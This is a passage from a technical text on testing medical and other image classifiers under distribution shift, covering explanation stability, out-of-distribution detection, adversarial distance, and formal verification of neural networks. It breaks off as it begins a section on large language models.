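Output-response rules, which software testers call metamorphic relations, state what should happen to a model's output when its input changes. Testers check these rules by comparing the model's outputs with each other, so the rules also work on images without labels.

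| Rule | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a tag doesn't change the answer | Fails on all 100 images | Passes |
| Strengthening the signs of disease never lowers the score | Passes | Passes |
| An image with all signs removed isn't called "diseased" | Fails on all 50 tagged images | Passes |

Sometimes a large drop in accuracy is the desired response. *Saliency-R1* (2026) added noise to either the main object or the background. Its retrained model lost more accuracy than the original model when the noise was on the object and less when it was on the background, as expected of a model that relies more on the object.

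Each rule needs its own justification. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared each X-ray's score with that of its mirror image and used the difference as a sign of unreliability. That is reasonable for most lung diseases, but mirroring should change the score if the model is meant to detect a heart on the wrong side of the chest. A similar rule can apply to explanations. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains networks so that the highlighted region moves with the object when the image is flipped.

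### Two changes at once

A model can withstand two changes separately and fail when they occur together. The extra loss is

interaction = loss(a and b) − loss(a) − loss(b)

Suppose one scanner fades the signal by 30% and a processing step subtracts 0.3 from L. Either change alone lowers L from 1 to 0.7 for a patient with L = 1, and the repaired classifier still classifies the patient correctly. Together they lower L to 0.4 and the score to −0.2, so the classifier misses every diseased patient in the test set. Each change causes no loss on its own, so the interaction accounts for the full 50-point loss.

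The pairwise design described earlier finds failures of this kind if the severities are high enough. Simulated changes should follow their real-world order. For example, movement blurs an image before the sensor adds noise, so a program that blurred the image after adding noise would smooth much of the noise away.

### Other hospitals, other years and small groups

Real data from another hospital includes combinations of changes that nobody thought to simulate. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* reports that AUC commonly falls by about 5 to 10 points between centres. It recommends locking the whole pipeline, including preprocessing, before measuring the drop, so that nobody adjusts the model to the new data first.

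In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the CheXpert collection and tested them on another collection, MIMIC-CXR. AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.935 to 0.810 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.914 to 0.836 for ResNet-50, so DenseNet-121 did better on CheXpert but worse on MIMIC-CXR. However, the CheXpert test had only 202 images, and the 95% interval for ResNet-50 ran from 0.809 to 0.989, so DenseNet-121's lead on that test may have been due to chance.

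AUC can also hide a serious failure because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Chapagai and colleagues kept the thresholds chosen at the training hospital when they tested at Stanford. DenseNet-121 went from detecting 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs to detecting 0.8%, although its AUC for that condition was still above 0.82. Testers should report both the ranking and the answers at the threshold doctors will use.

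A drop in performance doesn't show what caused it. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) separates the effects of differences in scanners, patients and image labelling. Holding one of these fixed also helps narrow down the cause, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did by comparing four collections using only X-rays taken from back to front.

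Tests on subgroups and later time periods often have too few cases. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* reports that its model for detecting arteries about to burst is robust to differences between the main scanner brands, but each brand had only 3 to 16 cases. The model detected every positive case from Philips scanners, but there were only two, so the result is compatible with missing as many as 78% of such cases. The time comparison split 30 cases into groups of 13 and 17. These tests could have revealed a large drop in performance, but they can't show that the model is robust.

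### Recording explanations with the outputs

For each image and condition, the tester should store the score, the answer, the attributions and the explainer's settings, including its random seed. The attributions must be for the same class before and after the change. If blur changes an answer from "diseased" to "healthy", comparing the map for "diseased" with the map for "healthy" would mix the effect of the blur with the difference between the classes. When the change moves or flips the image, the tester has to reverse the move or flip in the second map before comparing.

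Rank correlation measures whether features keep their order of importance. For n features without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the change in feature i's rank. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If three features start in the order disease, tag, age and the first two swap places, ρ is 0.5. A simpler measure is the overlap of the top k features, the number in both lists divided by the number in either. In this example the top two overlap completely although their order has changed. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, therefore also count how many positions hold the same feature, here one out of three.

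Neither measure shows whether the important features are the right ones. For that, the tester needs the share of attribution inside the relevant region. Gniewkowski (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation*, uses the share that falls on the labelled object. Chapagai and colleagues divide the share by the region's size, because hospitals frame the chest differently:

E = (share of attribution inside the region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

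If the chest covers 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image would give an E of 1.

### Reading the answer and the explanation together

The invented classifiers can produce all four combinations. The figures below are attributions with baseline (0, 0), disease first and tag second. "Stable" means that each feature's share stays the same.

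| Answer | Explanation | Example | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Repaired, signal fades to 75%: (2, 0) to (1.5, 0) | The model still uses the same features | They were the wrong features from the start, or the explainer can't detect the change |
| Stable | Changed | Original, L = 3, tag removed: (3, 3) to (3, 0) | Another feature was enough to keep the answer | Noise in the explainer, or an explainer that works badly on the new data |
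| Changed | Stable | Repaired, signal fades to 50%: (2, 0) to (1, 0) | The same feature has become too weak | A badly placed threshold, or a map too coarse to show the difference |
| Changed | Changed | Original, L = 1, tag removed: (1, 3) to (1, 0) | The model has lost a feature that the answer depended on | The maps explain different classes, or the change destroyed the evidence |

A changed answer may also be the right response, and a stable explanation isn't necessarily reassuring. When the disease signal fades in the input to the original classifier, the answer doesn't change and the gradient stays at (1, 3). But attributions with the zero baseline go from (1, 3) to (0, 3), so the tag's share rises from 75% to 100%. Rank correlation doesn't detect this rise because the tag ranks first throughout.

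This is why a stability test also needs the feature list and the output-response rules. In the faded image, the rule about removing all signs fails no matter how the tester measures the change in explanation.

### Subtracting the explainer's own noise

Zafar and colleagues rejected LIME for drift tests because they could not have told its random variation from a real change. Another solution is to run the explainer several times on both versions of the image and compute

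change = D(clean, changed) − ½ [D(clean, clean) + D(changed, changed)]

Each D is the average squared difference between attributions from separate runs. Suppose the tag's true attribution falls from 3 to 2 and each run adds random error with a variance of 0.25. The average squared difference is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 between two runs on the same image, and 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 between a clean run and a changed run. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the square of the true change. With few runs, the result can be negative, which means there is no detectable change.

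Correlations can be compared more informally. If explanations from repeated runs on one image correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.78 between explanations of the clean and blurred images is little evidence that blurring had an effect. Testers can also measure how much explanations vary between models that should be equivalent. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) made ten pruned variants of each network and, for each image, averaged the 45 pairwise correlations between the variants' maps.

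Repeating a run doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. In a controlled experiment, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small network's ordinary activations and then shifted the data step by step. The autoencoder's explanations became steadily less faithful. If an explainer passed a deletion test on clean images, the test should therefore be repeated on the changed ones.

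Which network's explanations appear more stable can also depend on the explainer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps from two stages of training, using 2,430 X-rays that three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, the overlap between the highlighted areas was 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a related explainer, the order reversed, with 0.64 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201. Because the classifications had not changed, an accuracy test on these images would have shown no difference between the two stages.

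### Damage changes answers and explanations together

Artificial corruption usually affects both a network's accuracy and the areas of an image it highlights. *AR2* (2025) reports that damaging images shifts these areas, and that the shifts correlate strongly with lost accuracy. The size of the shift also depends on the type of damage. In a malaria classifier, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that severe noise moved the heatmaps far more than severe blur did.

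Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three models that first score an image on named concepts and then choose a class from those scores. The concept scores are thus part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterwards. The researchers applied ten corruptions at five severities, including simulated sensor faults. At the highest severity, averaged over the corruptions, the results on ImageNet were:

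| Measure | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 27% | 35% | 32% |
| Images whose top concept changed | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| Rank correlation of concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A changed concept was still a poor sign that a particular answer was wrong. If the top concept changed in 91% of images and 27% of answers were right, then at least 18% of images had both a new top concept and a right answer. For the other two models, the minimums are 18% and 14%. More severe damage causes both more errors and more changes in explanation, so the two will correlate across severities even if a changed explanation doesn't indicate which answers are wrong among equally damaged images.

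Zhang, Prasse and colleagues used the concept changes to improve accuracy on corrupted images. They measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, kept the most stable concepts and retrained the last layer. At medium severity, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on a set of bird photographs. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never improved on the original models.

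### At a new hospital, explanations rarely identified the errors

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test of explanations under a natural shift. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 of each network's decisions across the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Their main explainer was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a late layer's activations into a heatmap. For each positive finding, they measured the concentration of attribution on the chest (E) and tested whether E distinguished correct findings from false alarms.

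Explanations changed between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, attribution became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. Average AUC for the findings each site shared with the NIH fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Less concentrated attribution therefore accompanied both a loss and a gain in AUC, although cleaner labels may account for some of the gain.

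The table shows how well two signals separated DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance of the score from the threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding E to a detector that was fitted on NIH data and already used confidence and the mirror-image test.

| Test site | Confidence | Attribution on the chest | Effect of adding attribution |
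|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In Hanoi, attribution on the chest carried some information, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, among findings of similar confidence, the false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi this relation was reversed, probably in large part because the mix of findings was different. LIME and SHAP showed a similar pattern for this network. For the second network, a vision transformer, adding E never raised the score by more than 0.005.

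This is strong evidence against using E as an alarm, but E is a coarse measure. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a network that relied on drains would still get a high E. A region drawn around each disease might work better, but experts would have to draw the regions at each new hospital, which is the labour an automatic alarm is meant to save.

Smaller studies had similar results. Zhang, Lam and colleagues looked at DenseNet-121's confident diagnoses of a collapsed lung in MIMIC-CXR. The heatmap was concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct cases and in all eight false alarms. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) tested the prediction that wrong answers would have more attribution at the image's edges. The average was higher for the correct answers, but with only six predictions of each kind, the difference could easily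 be chance.

Confidence is only a modest signal and needs checking at each site. Zhang, Lam and colleagues adjusted their networks' confidence using data from the first collection. On the second collection, this adjustment raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 72.1% to 76.4%.

Some systems adjust themselves to a new hospital's unlabelled images. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 17 options, including no adjustment, in 2,958 runs on tissue images. Their stability index averages six measures of agreement between heatmaps from before and after the adjustment, and 1 means no change. One method, T3A, had an index of 1.000 while AUC fell by 13.4 points on average, because T3A changes only the final classification step and the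 heatmaps described the earlier layers. An explanation has to cover the whole system in use, including any adjustments made to it. Across the benchmark, one measure of heatmap change had a correlation of only 0.33 with the size of the change in AUC.

### Explanation change as a drift alarm

Explanations may still help detect that a population of inputs has changed, even if they can't identify individual errors. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier to distinguish the explanations of old data from those of new data. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them, so the model is using its features in much the same way as before.

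Because Shapley values add up to the score minus a constant, two inputs with different scores must differ in at least one Shapley value. However, inputs can have different Shapley values and still get the same score. For example, if a model computes a + b, where a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 2, and the two swap ranges, the distribution of attributions changes even though the distribution of scores stays the same.

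This method can detect changes that checks of single inputs miss. In one experiment, the model had learned to multiply two inputs, and the researchers raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, tests on each input alone found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The method can also avoid flagging harmless changes. If a new hospital tags every image, the repaired classifier's attributions for the tag stay at 0, while the original classifier's attributions change immediately.

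No such alarm can guarantee that the model is still accurate. Suppose a harmless condition at the new hospital produces the same visible signs as the disease. The repaired classifier would give these patients the same scores and explanations as patients with the disease, and only correct labels would reveal the errors. Zafar and colleagues found a related failure when they added noise to tabular data, including criminal-justice records. SHAP's ranking of features could remain stable while the model's performance fell and false positives rose for some protected groups.

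Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether a model's explanations can change before its performance falls. Their models classified networks of linked points, and each model produced a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Many of the simulated networks contained two patterns, either of which was enough to identify the class. The researchers gradually removed one pattern, then the other. The explanations changed as the first pattern disappeared, but the answers stayed right until the second disappeared too.

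They ran 30 trials of each kind of change. They had predicted a warning for four of the gradual changes. In three of these, their main signal came a median of 8 to 13 steps before the 90% guarantee failed. In the fourth it came 14 steps too late, though a second signal, which they added after seeing this result, came in time. When both patterns vanished together, there was no useful warning. When only the background became denser, the guarantee failed in all 30 trials and the main signal never responded.

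The warning depended on the model having a second feature to fall back on. Szandala and Raczkowski tested this before any drift by deleting the first pattern and measuring the accuracy that remained. When points gradually disappeared from the networks, the main signal came a median of 29 steps early for the 18 models that kept at least 96%, and 3.5 steps late for the other 12. Developers can run the same check on labelled data before relying on an alarm based on explanations, but they have to guess which feature will disappear first.

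## Testing the changes that nobody planned for

Every test in the previous section began with a change that somebody had thought of. Testers use indirect methods to prepare for unforeseen changes. They can keep part of the data out of training and use it to stand in for unexpected inputs, or add a detector that flags unusual inputs. They can also search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, or try to prove that no change within a certain region alters it.

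### Holding out part of the data

In a held-out test, developers leave a whole hospital, class or time period out of training and use it only for testing. Unlike test data from a random split, a held-out hospital's data has different accidental patterns from the training data.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign benchmark whose designers trained small image networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones. One network classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs. Another did slightly worse on German signs (95.3%) but better on Chinese ones (83.9%). The designers kept only the kinds of sign that also occur in the German data, 23 of 62 Belgian classes and 15 of 58 Chinese ones. The benchmark therefore doesn't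 test how the networks handle unfamiliar kinds of sign, which would matter most to a driver abroad.

Developers can hold out a condition from the training data instead of a place. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained skin-lesion classifiers only on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on photographs with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink. For pictures of metal nuts, they held out a type of defect. Any label the network could give to pictures with that defect was wrong, so it should not have classified them.

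The sample size in such a test is the number of hospitals, not the number of images. If a classifier passes at three randomly chosen hospitals, the formula for tests without a failure gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. If it passes at ten, the bound is still 26%.

Holding out each hospital in turn can also miss a shortcut. Suppose only hospital A uses tags. When developers hold out A, the network trains on B and C, which have no tags, so it can't learn to rely on them. Passing the test at A is then no evidence that the final network ignores tags, because that network trains on all three hospitals and may well learn the shortcut.

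A new hospital often has no labelled data at first. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, using 29 shifted test sets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruption, but not for the full range of real shifts.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score for how much it resembles the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score too low. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detectors use the model's output and treat low confidence as a warning. Others use activations. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's activations a lie from the training average μ, relative to the usual variation Σ:

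d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

In the invented test set, with L and T standing in for activations, d² is about 1 for the 98 images that fit the pattern and 50 for the two that break it. Confidence is also lower for those two, with a score of 1 or −1 instead of 2 or −2. But a tagged patient with L = 3 has a d² of 209, so the detector would reject this correct diagnosis before either error. A child's X-ray with L = 1 and a tag has a d² of 1, because neither L nor T records age.

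Detectors can also compute their score from explanations. GAIA checks for abnormal attributions, and PCX compares the concepts behind a prediction with those typical of its class. Anthony and colleagues included both among the 40 detectors they tested. PCX distinguished skin photographs with colour charts from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 0.95, close to that of the Mahalanobis distance. GAIA scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. All three scored between 0.64 and 0.66 at detecting ink in colours unlike a lesion's.

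Most of the 40 detectors did worse when the strange object looked unlike the thing the network examines. Red ink on a reddish lesion, surprisingly, was easier to detect than green ink. Performance dropped by an average of 7.1 points for detectors based on activations and 1.5 for those based on outputs. To check the cause, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

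The formula for d² suggests a reason. The invented images have 49 times as much variance along the line where L and T rise together as they do across it, so a change of the same size along that line adds only 1/49 as much to d². Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour also tended to follow directions of high variance. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. Varying the colours during training helped some detectors and harmed others.

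Those scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because they come from the best of many settings for each detector, and a developer who doesn't know what changes to expect can't choose settings that way. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed with the kind of image the model was built for, so a benchmark can't settle which one to use.

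Small changes are especially hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors that need no retraining on altered versions of ImageNet. They performed close to chance when the change was small, and most had an AUC of about 0.74 to 0.76 when it was larger. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) set a harder task, in which detectors had to pick out new classes while the familiar classes appeared in unusual forms, such as sketches. Most scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's own method reached 0.80. A new hospital poses a similar problem, because every image looks slightly different and only a few show an unknown disease.

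An alarm also doesn't show what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. The staff wouldn't know whether to retake the X-ray or call a specialist. Most alarms may also be false. If 1% of images are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of ordinary images, only about 14% of its alarms are for unfamiliar images.

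### Searching for the smallest change

In a worst-case search, a program repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers the current answer's score fastest, keeping the total change within a limit ε. Counterfactual explainers run a similar search but look for changes that people can interpret. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard image in which turning just one pixel green made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

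The size of the smallest change that flips the answer is the input's distance to the decision boundary, and testers often use it as a robustness score. For a linear classifier it is the score divided by the length of the list of weights. For the tagged image with L = 1, that gives

|L + 3T − 2| / √(1² + 3²) = 2/√10 ≈ 0.63

The nearest point on the boundary is L = 0.8 and T = 0.4, but no real image matches it because a tag is either present or absent. The nearest real image that gets a different answer is the untagged one, at a distance of 1.

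For most networks nobody can calculate the distance exactly. A successful search gives an upper limit, since the boundary can't be farther away than the altered input the search found. Only a proof gives a lower limit. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues point out in *Don't Lie to Me!* that failing to find such an input doesn't show that none exists.

The distance can also make the wrong model look more robust. The repaired classifier, z = 2L − 1, has a distance of 0.5 for the same image, which is smaller than the distance for the classifier with the shortcut. If the hospital recorded L on a scale from 0 to 300, the distances would be 0.67 for the original and 50 for the repaired classifier, and the ranking would reverse.

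A guarantee that covers only small pixel changes is little evidence of how a network will handle fog or a new scanner. A typical limit of ε = 1/255 lets each pixel change by one brightness level. Raising the exposure by 20%, which is within the chest classifier's expected variation, raises a pixel from level 150 to 180. Fog changes thousands of pixels by similar amounts, though a person still recognises the scene. A much larger ε doesn't solve this, because the region it covers soon includes images that should get a different answer. For the repaired classifier, any distance above 0.5 includes patients whose signs are too faint for a diagnosis.

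With a new disease, the network's answer may be wrong to begin with, and the guarantee ensures only that it won't change. In the invented example, every tagged image gets a stable "diseased" label, including images of healthy patients.

Testers can define the region by something more realistic than pixel changes. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network, attached to the first, generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The region is then a range of values for these inputs. A proof still covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it excludes fog unless someone thought to include it.

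### Proving that no change flips the answer

Formal verification checks whether the network's answer changes for any input in a given region. A verifier, the program that runs this check, proves that the answer never changes, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The tagged image has L = 1 and T = 1. If L can take any value from 0 to 3 while T stays at 1, the lowest possible score is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is always "diseased". If T can vary while L stays at 1, the score can fall to −1, and the untagged image is a counterexample.

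Networks with intermediate units take more work to verify because the units switch on and off. Verifiers usually begin by calculating the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. In the small network from the explanation of LRP, h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a − b) and the output is h₁ + h₂. If a ranges from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2, then h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at least 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 for the output, but the true minimum is 2. The bound is too low because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach their minimum on the same input.

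If the answer changes when the output falls below 1.5, this bound is too loose to prove that the answer stays the same, so the verifier splits the region. Where a is at least b, the output is 2a. Where a is less than b, it is a + b. Both are at least 2, so the answer doesn't change anywhere in the region. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these units. Verifiers that skip the splitting are faster, but their results are inconclusive more often.

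Research teams compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, and the 2026 ranking lists 13 tools. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. The largest benchmark network has 138 million weights, and its tasks allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark vision transformers are tiny compared with those in use. They have two or three layers, classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy, and are tested with changes of at most 1/255 per value.

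The designers of the transformer benchmark left out images whose classification an attack could change or that a simple method could easily verify. A tool's score on it therefore doesn't estimate how many ordinary images are safe. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted region, because one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both have counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still decide cases very close to the boundary.

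### What a robustness proof leaves out

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, criticize the definitions of robustness. Global robustness extends local robustness from one input to every possible input, and they prove that a classifier with continuous inputs can have it only if it always gives the same answer. On any path from a "healthy" input to a "diseased" one, the answer has to change somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. In the invented example, the answer for untagged images changes at L = 2, so images with L = 1.999 and L = 2.001 get different answers.

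So proving robustness for sampled images can't prove it for all images. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certifying robustness is futile and that VNN-COMP's random sampling is misguided. These conclusions seem too strong. A proof for one image remains valid for that image, and an image from a patient on the borderline between healthy and diseased should be close to the network's decision boundary. If verification succeeds for 300 randomly chosen images, developers can also say with 95% confidence that it would fail for at most 1% of images of the same kind. But that limit applies only to images like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover unexpected inputs.

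One response is to have the model give no answer for inputs near the boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva think verifiers are better used to compute explanations.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A sufficient feature set is a set S of input features that guarantees the prediction when they stay fixed, whatever the others do within a stated range. Formally, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i

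To find such a set, a program starts with all features fixed and frees them one by one. After each step, the verifier checks whether any permitted change to the freed features can alter the answer. If one can, the program fixes the feature it just freed again; otherwise that feature stays free.

For the tagged image with L = 1, the program first lets L vary over its full range. The score stays at 1 or more, so L remains free. When the program also lets T vary over its full range, the score can fall to −2, so T has to stay fixed. The tag alone is therefore a sufficient feature set, but the disease signal alone isn't, because removing the tag changes the answer. This result proves that the classifier diagnoses the disease in every patient whose image has a tag, whereas the tag's attribution of 3 can be disputed over the choice of baseline.

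The method still depends on choosing the right image. For the untagged patient with L = 3, the disease signal alone is sufficient, so the classifier looks sound, as it did with several attribution methods. The result also depends on the order in which features are freed. If a network can recognise a hospital by either its tag or its scanner, freeing either one first leaves only the other as the explanation. Each resulting set is correct and minimal, meaning that no feature in it can be freed, but it includes only one of the two shortcuts.

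Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, proved that any sound and complete verifier that can hold features fixed can find a minimal set this way, with at most one query per feature. A feature that fails once never needs a second test, because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the answer. They also proved a duality between minimal sufficient sets and change sets. A set of features is a change set if altering them can flip the answer but altering only some of them cannot. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every change set. With the tag and scanner, the only change set is the pair, so either feature alone is sufficient. For the untagged patient with L = 1, whom the classifier classifies as healthy, either raising L or adding a tag would flip the answer, so only the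 two features together are sufficient.

Earlier exact methods could explain networks with about 20 units. Huang and Marques-Silva explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units but only five inputs, allowing up to 80 minutes per query. If a query runs out of time, the program keeps the feature it was testing fixed, so the resulting set of fixed features is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

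Images have hundreds of inputs. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the method to handwritten digits and traffic signs, starting by freeing the pixels that affected the network's confidence least. The table compares the results with those of LIME and Anchors, a related method that selects image segments.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: time | Signs: pixels | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
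| VeriX | 181 of 784 | 175 s | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

The explanations for digits often included black background pixels. A "2" needs some pixels to stay black, since white pixels there could turn it into a "0" or a "3".

Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors by combining its explanations with other images from the same dataset. The prediction stayed the same through 1,000 such changes per image for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. They credit VeriX with 100%, but its guarantee covers changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for signs, far smaller than replacing the background. VeriX's explanations also depend on this limit, ε. For one digit, every pixel was irrelevant at a limit of 1%, and the explanation included more pixels as the limit rose.

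The process is slower for larger networks. With a 3% limit, VeriX took an average of 3.6 hours per traffic sign for a convolutional network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents a faster algorithm, FaVeX. It tries to free features in batches before testing them individually, reuses case splits from earlier queries, and starts each search for a counterexample from the previous near miss. On small networks, these changes made it up to 16 times as fast as the better of two earlier strategies.

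They also changed what happens when a query runs out of time. The program labels the feature "unknown" and frees it anyway, which makes counterexamples for later features easier to find. The explanation then consists of features with a known counterexample and unknown ones. The two small networks in this table use the older definition and the other two use the new one:

| Network | Units | Images | Limit ε | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
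|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 s |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 10 min |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 min |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | Photographs | 16/255 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 min |

Under the older definition, explaining CNN-7's prediction for a photograph took about seven hours and produced no counterexamples. The new definition produced counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels. However, a tester learns little from an explanation that covers 72% of the picture, and the figures for CNN-7 are averages over only three images. CNN-3 and CNN-7 were also easier to verify than most networks of their size because their developers had trained them for verification.

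Verified bounds can also produce attributions, which may be easier to read. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues measure how much fixing a feature improves the worst-case score. If L and T can each move by 0.5 from the tagged image with L = 1, the score can fall to 0. Fixing the tag raises this minimum to 1.5 and fixing the disease signal raises it to 0.5, so the tag again counts three times as much. The bounds cover every permitted change, whereas LIME would need more than 10¹⁹ samples to try every combination of 64 image segments.

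Other researchers make the network easier to verify. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and refines it until the explanation is minimal. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses models that, like the invented classifier, add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. From the tagged image with L = 1, the disease signal can lower the score by at most 1 and the tag by at most 3. A program can rank the features by these amounts and quickly find how many it can free before the score of 2 could fall to zero. The number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. According to the paper, verification is still too slow for state-of-the-art networks, which don't have this structure.

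## Applying the checks to large language models

Large language models are far too big for the proofs described above, and their inputs are harder to describe. A model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), scores every possible next token, adds one to the text and repeats. The input has no fixed columns like L and T, and there is no agreed list of the features a model might use. A name, a sarcastic tone or a bug in a program could each be a feature. The output is also text, and it can differ from run to run. A tester therefore has to define a behaviour, such as "recommends the wrong dose", and measure how often it occurs.

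Some of the earlier checks still work, but others don't:

| Check | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing a suspected feature | Works, by editing the prompt and sampling many answers |
| Null models | Work, and cost little if the tester only randomises the weights |
| Planted shortcuts | Work, though researchers usually retrain an existing model because a new one costs too much |
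| Deleting features | Easier with internal units than with words, since deleting words can leave ungrammatical text |
| Upper bounds from tests without a failure | Hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts |
| Partial dependence and ALE curves | Rarely apply, because text has no columns |
| Proofs that no small change alters the answer | Don't carry over, because one word can reverse a text's meaning |

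### Probes and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, the model computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe predicts a property of the text from one of these lists, a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

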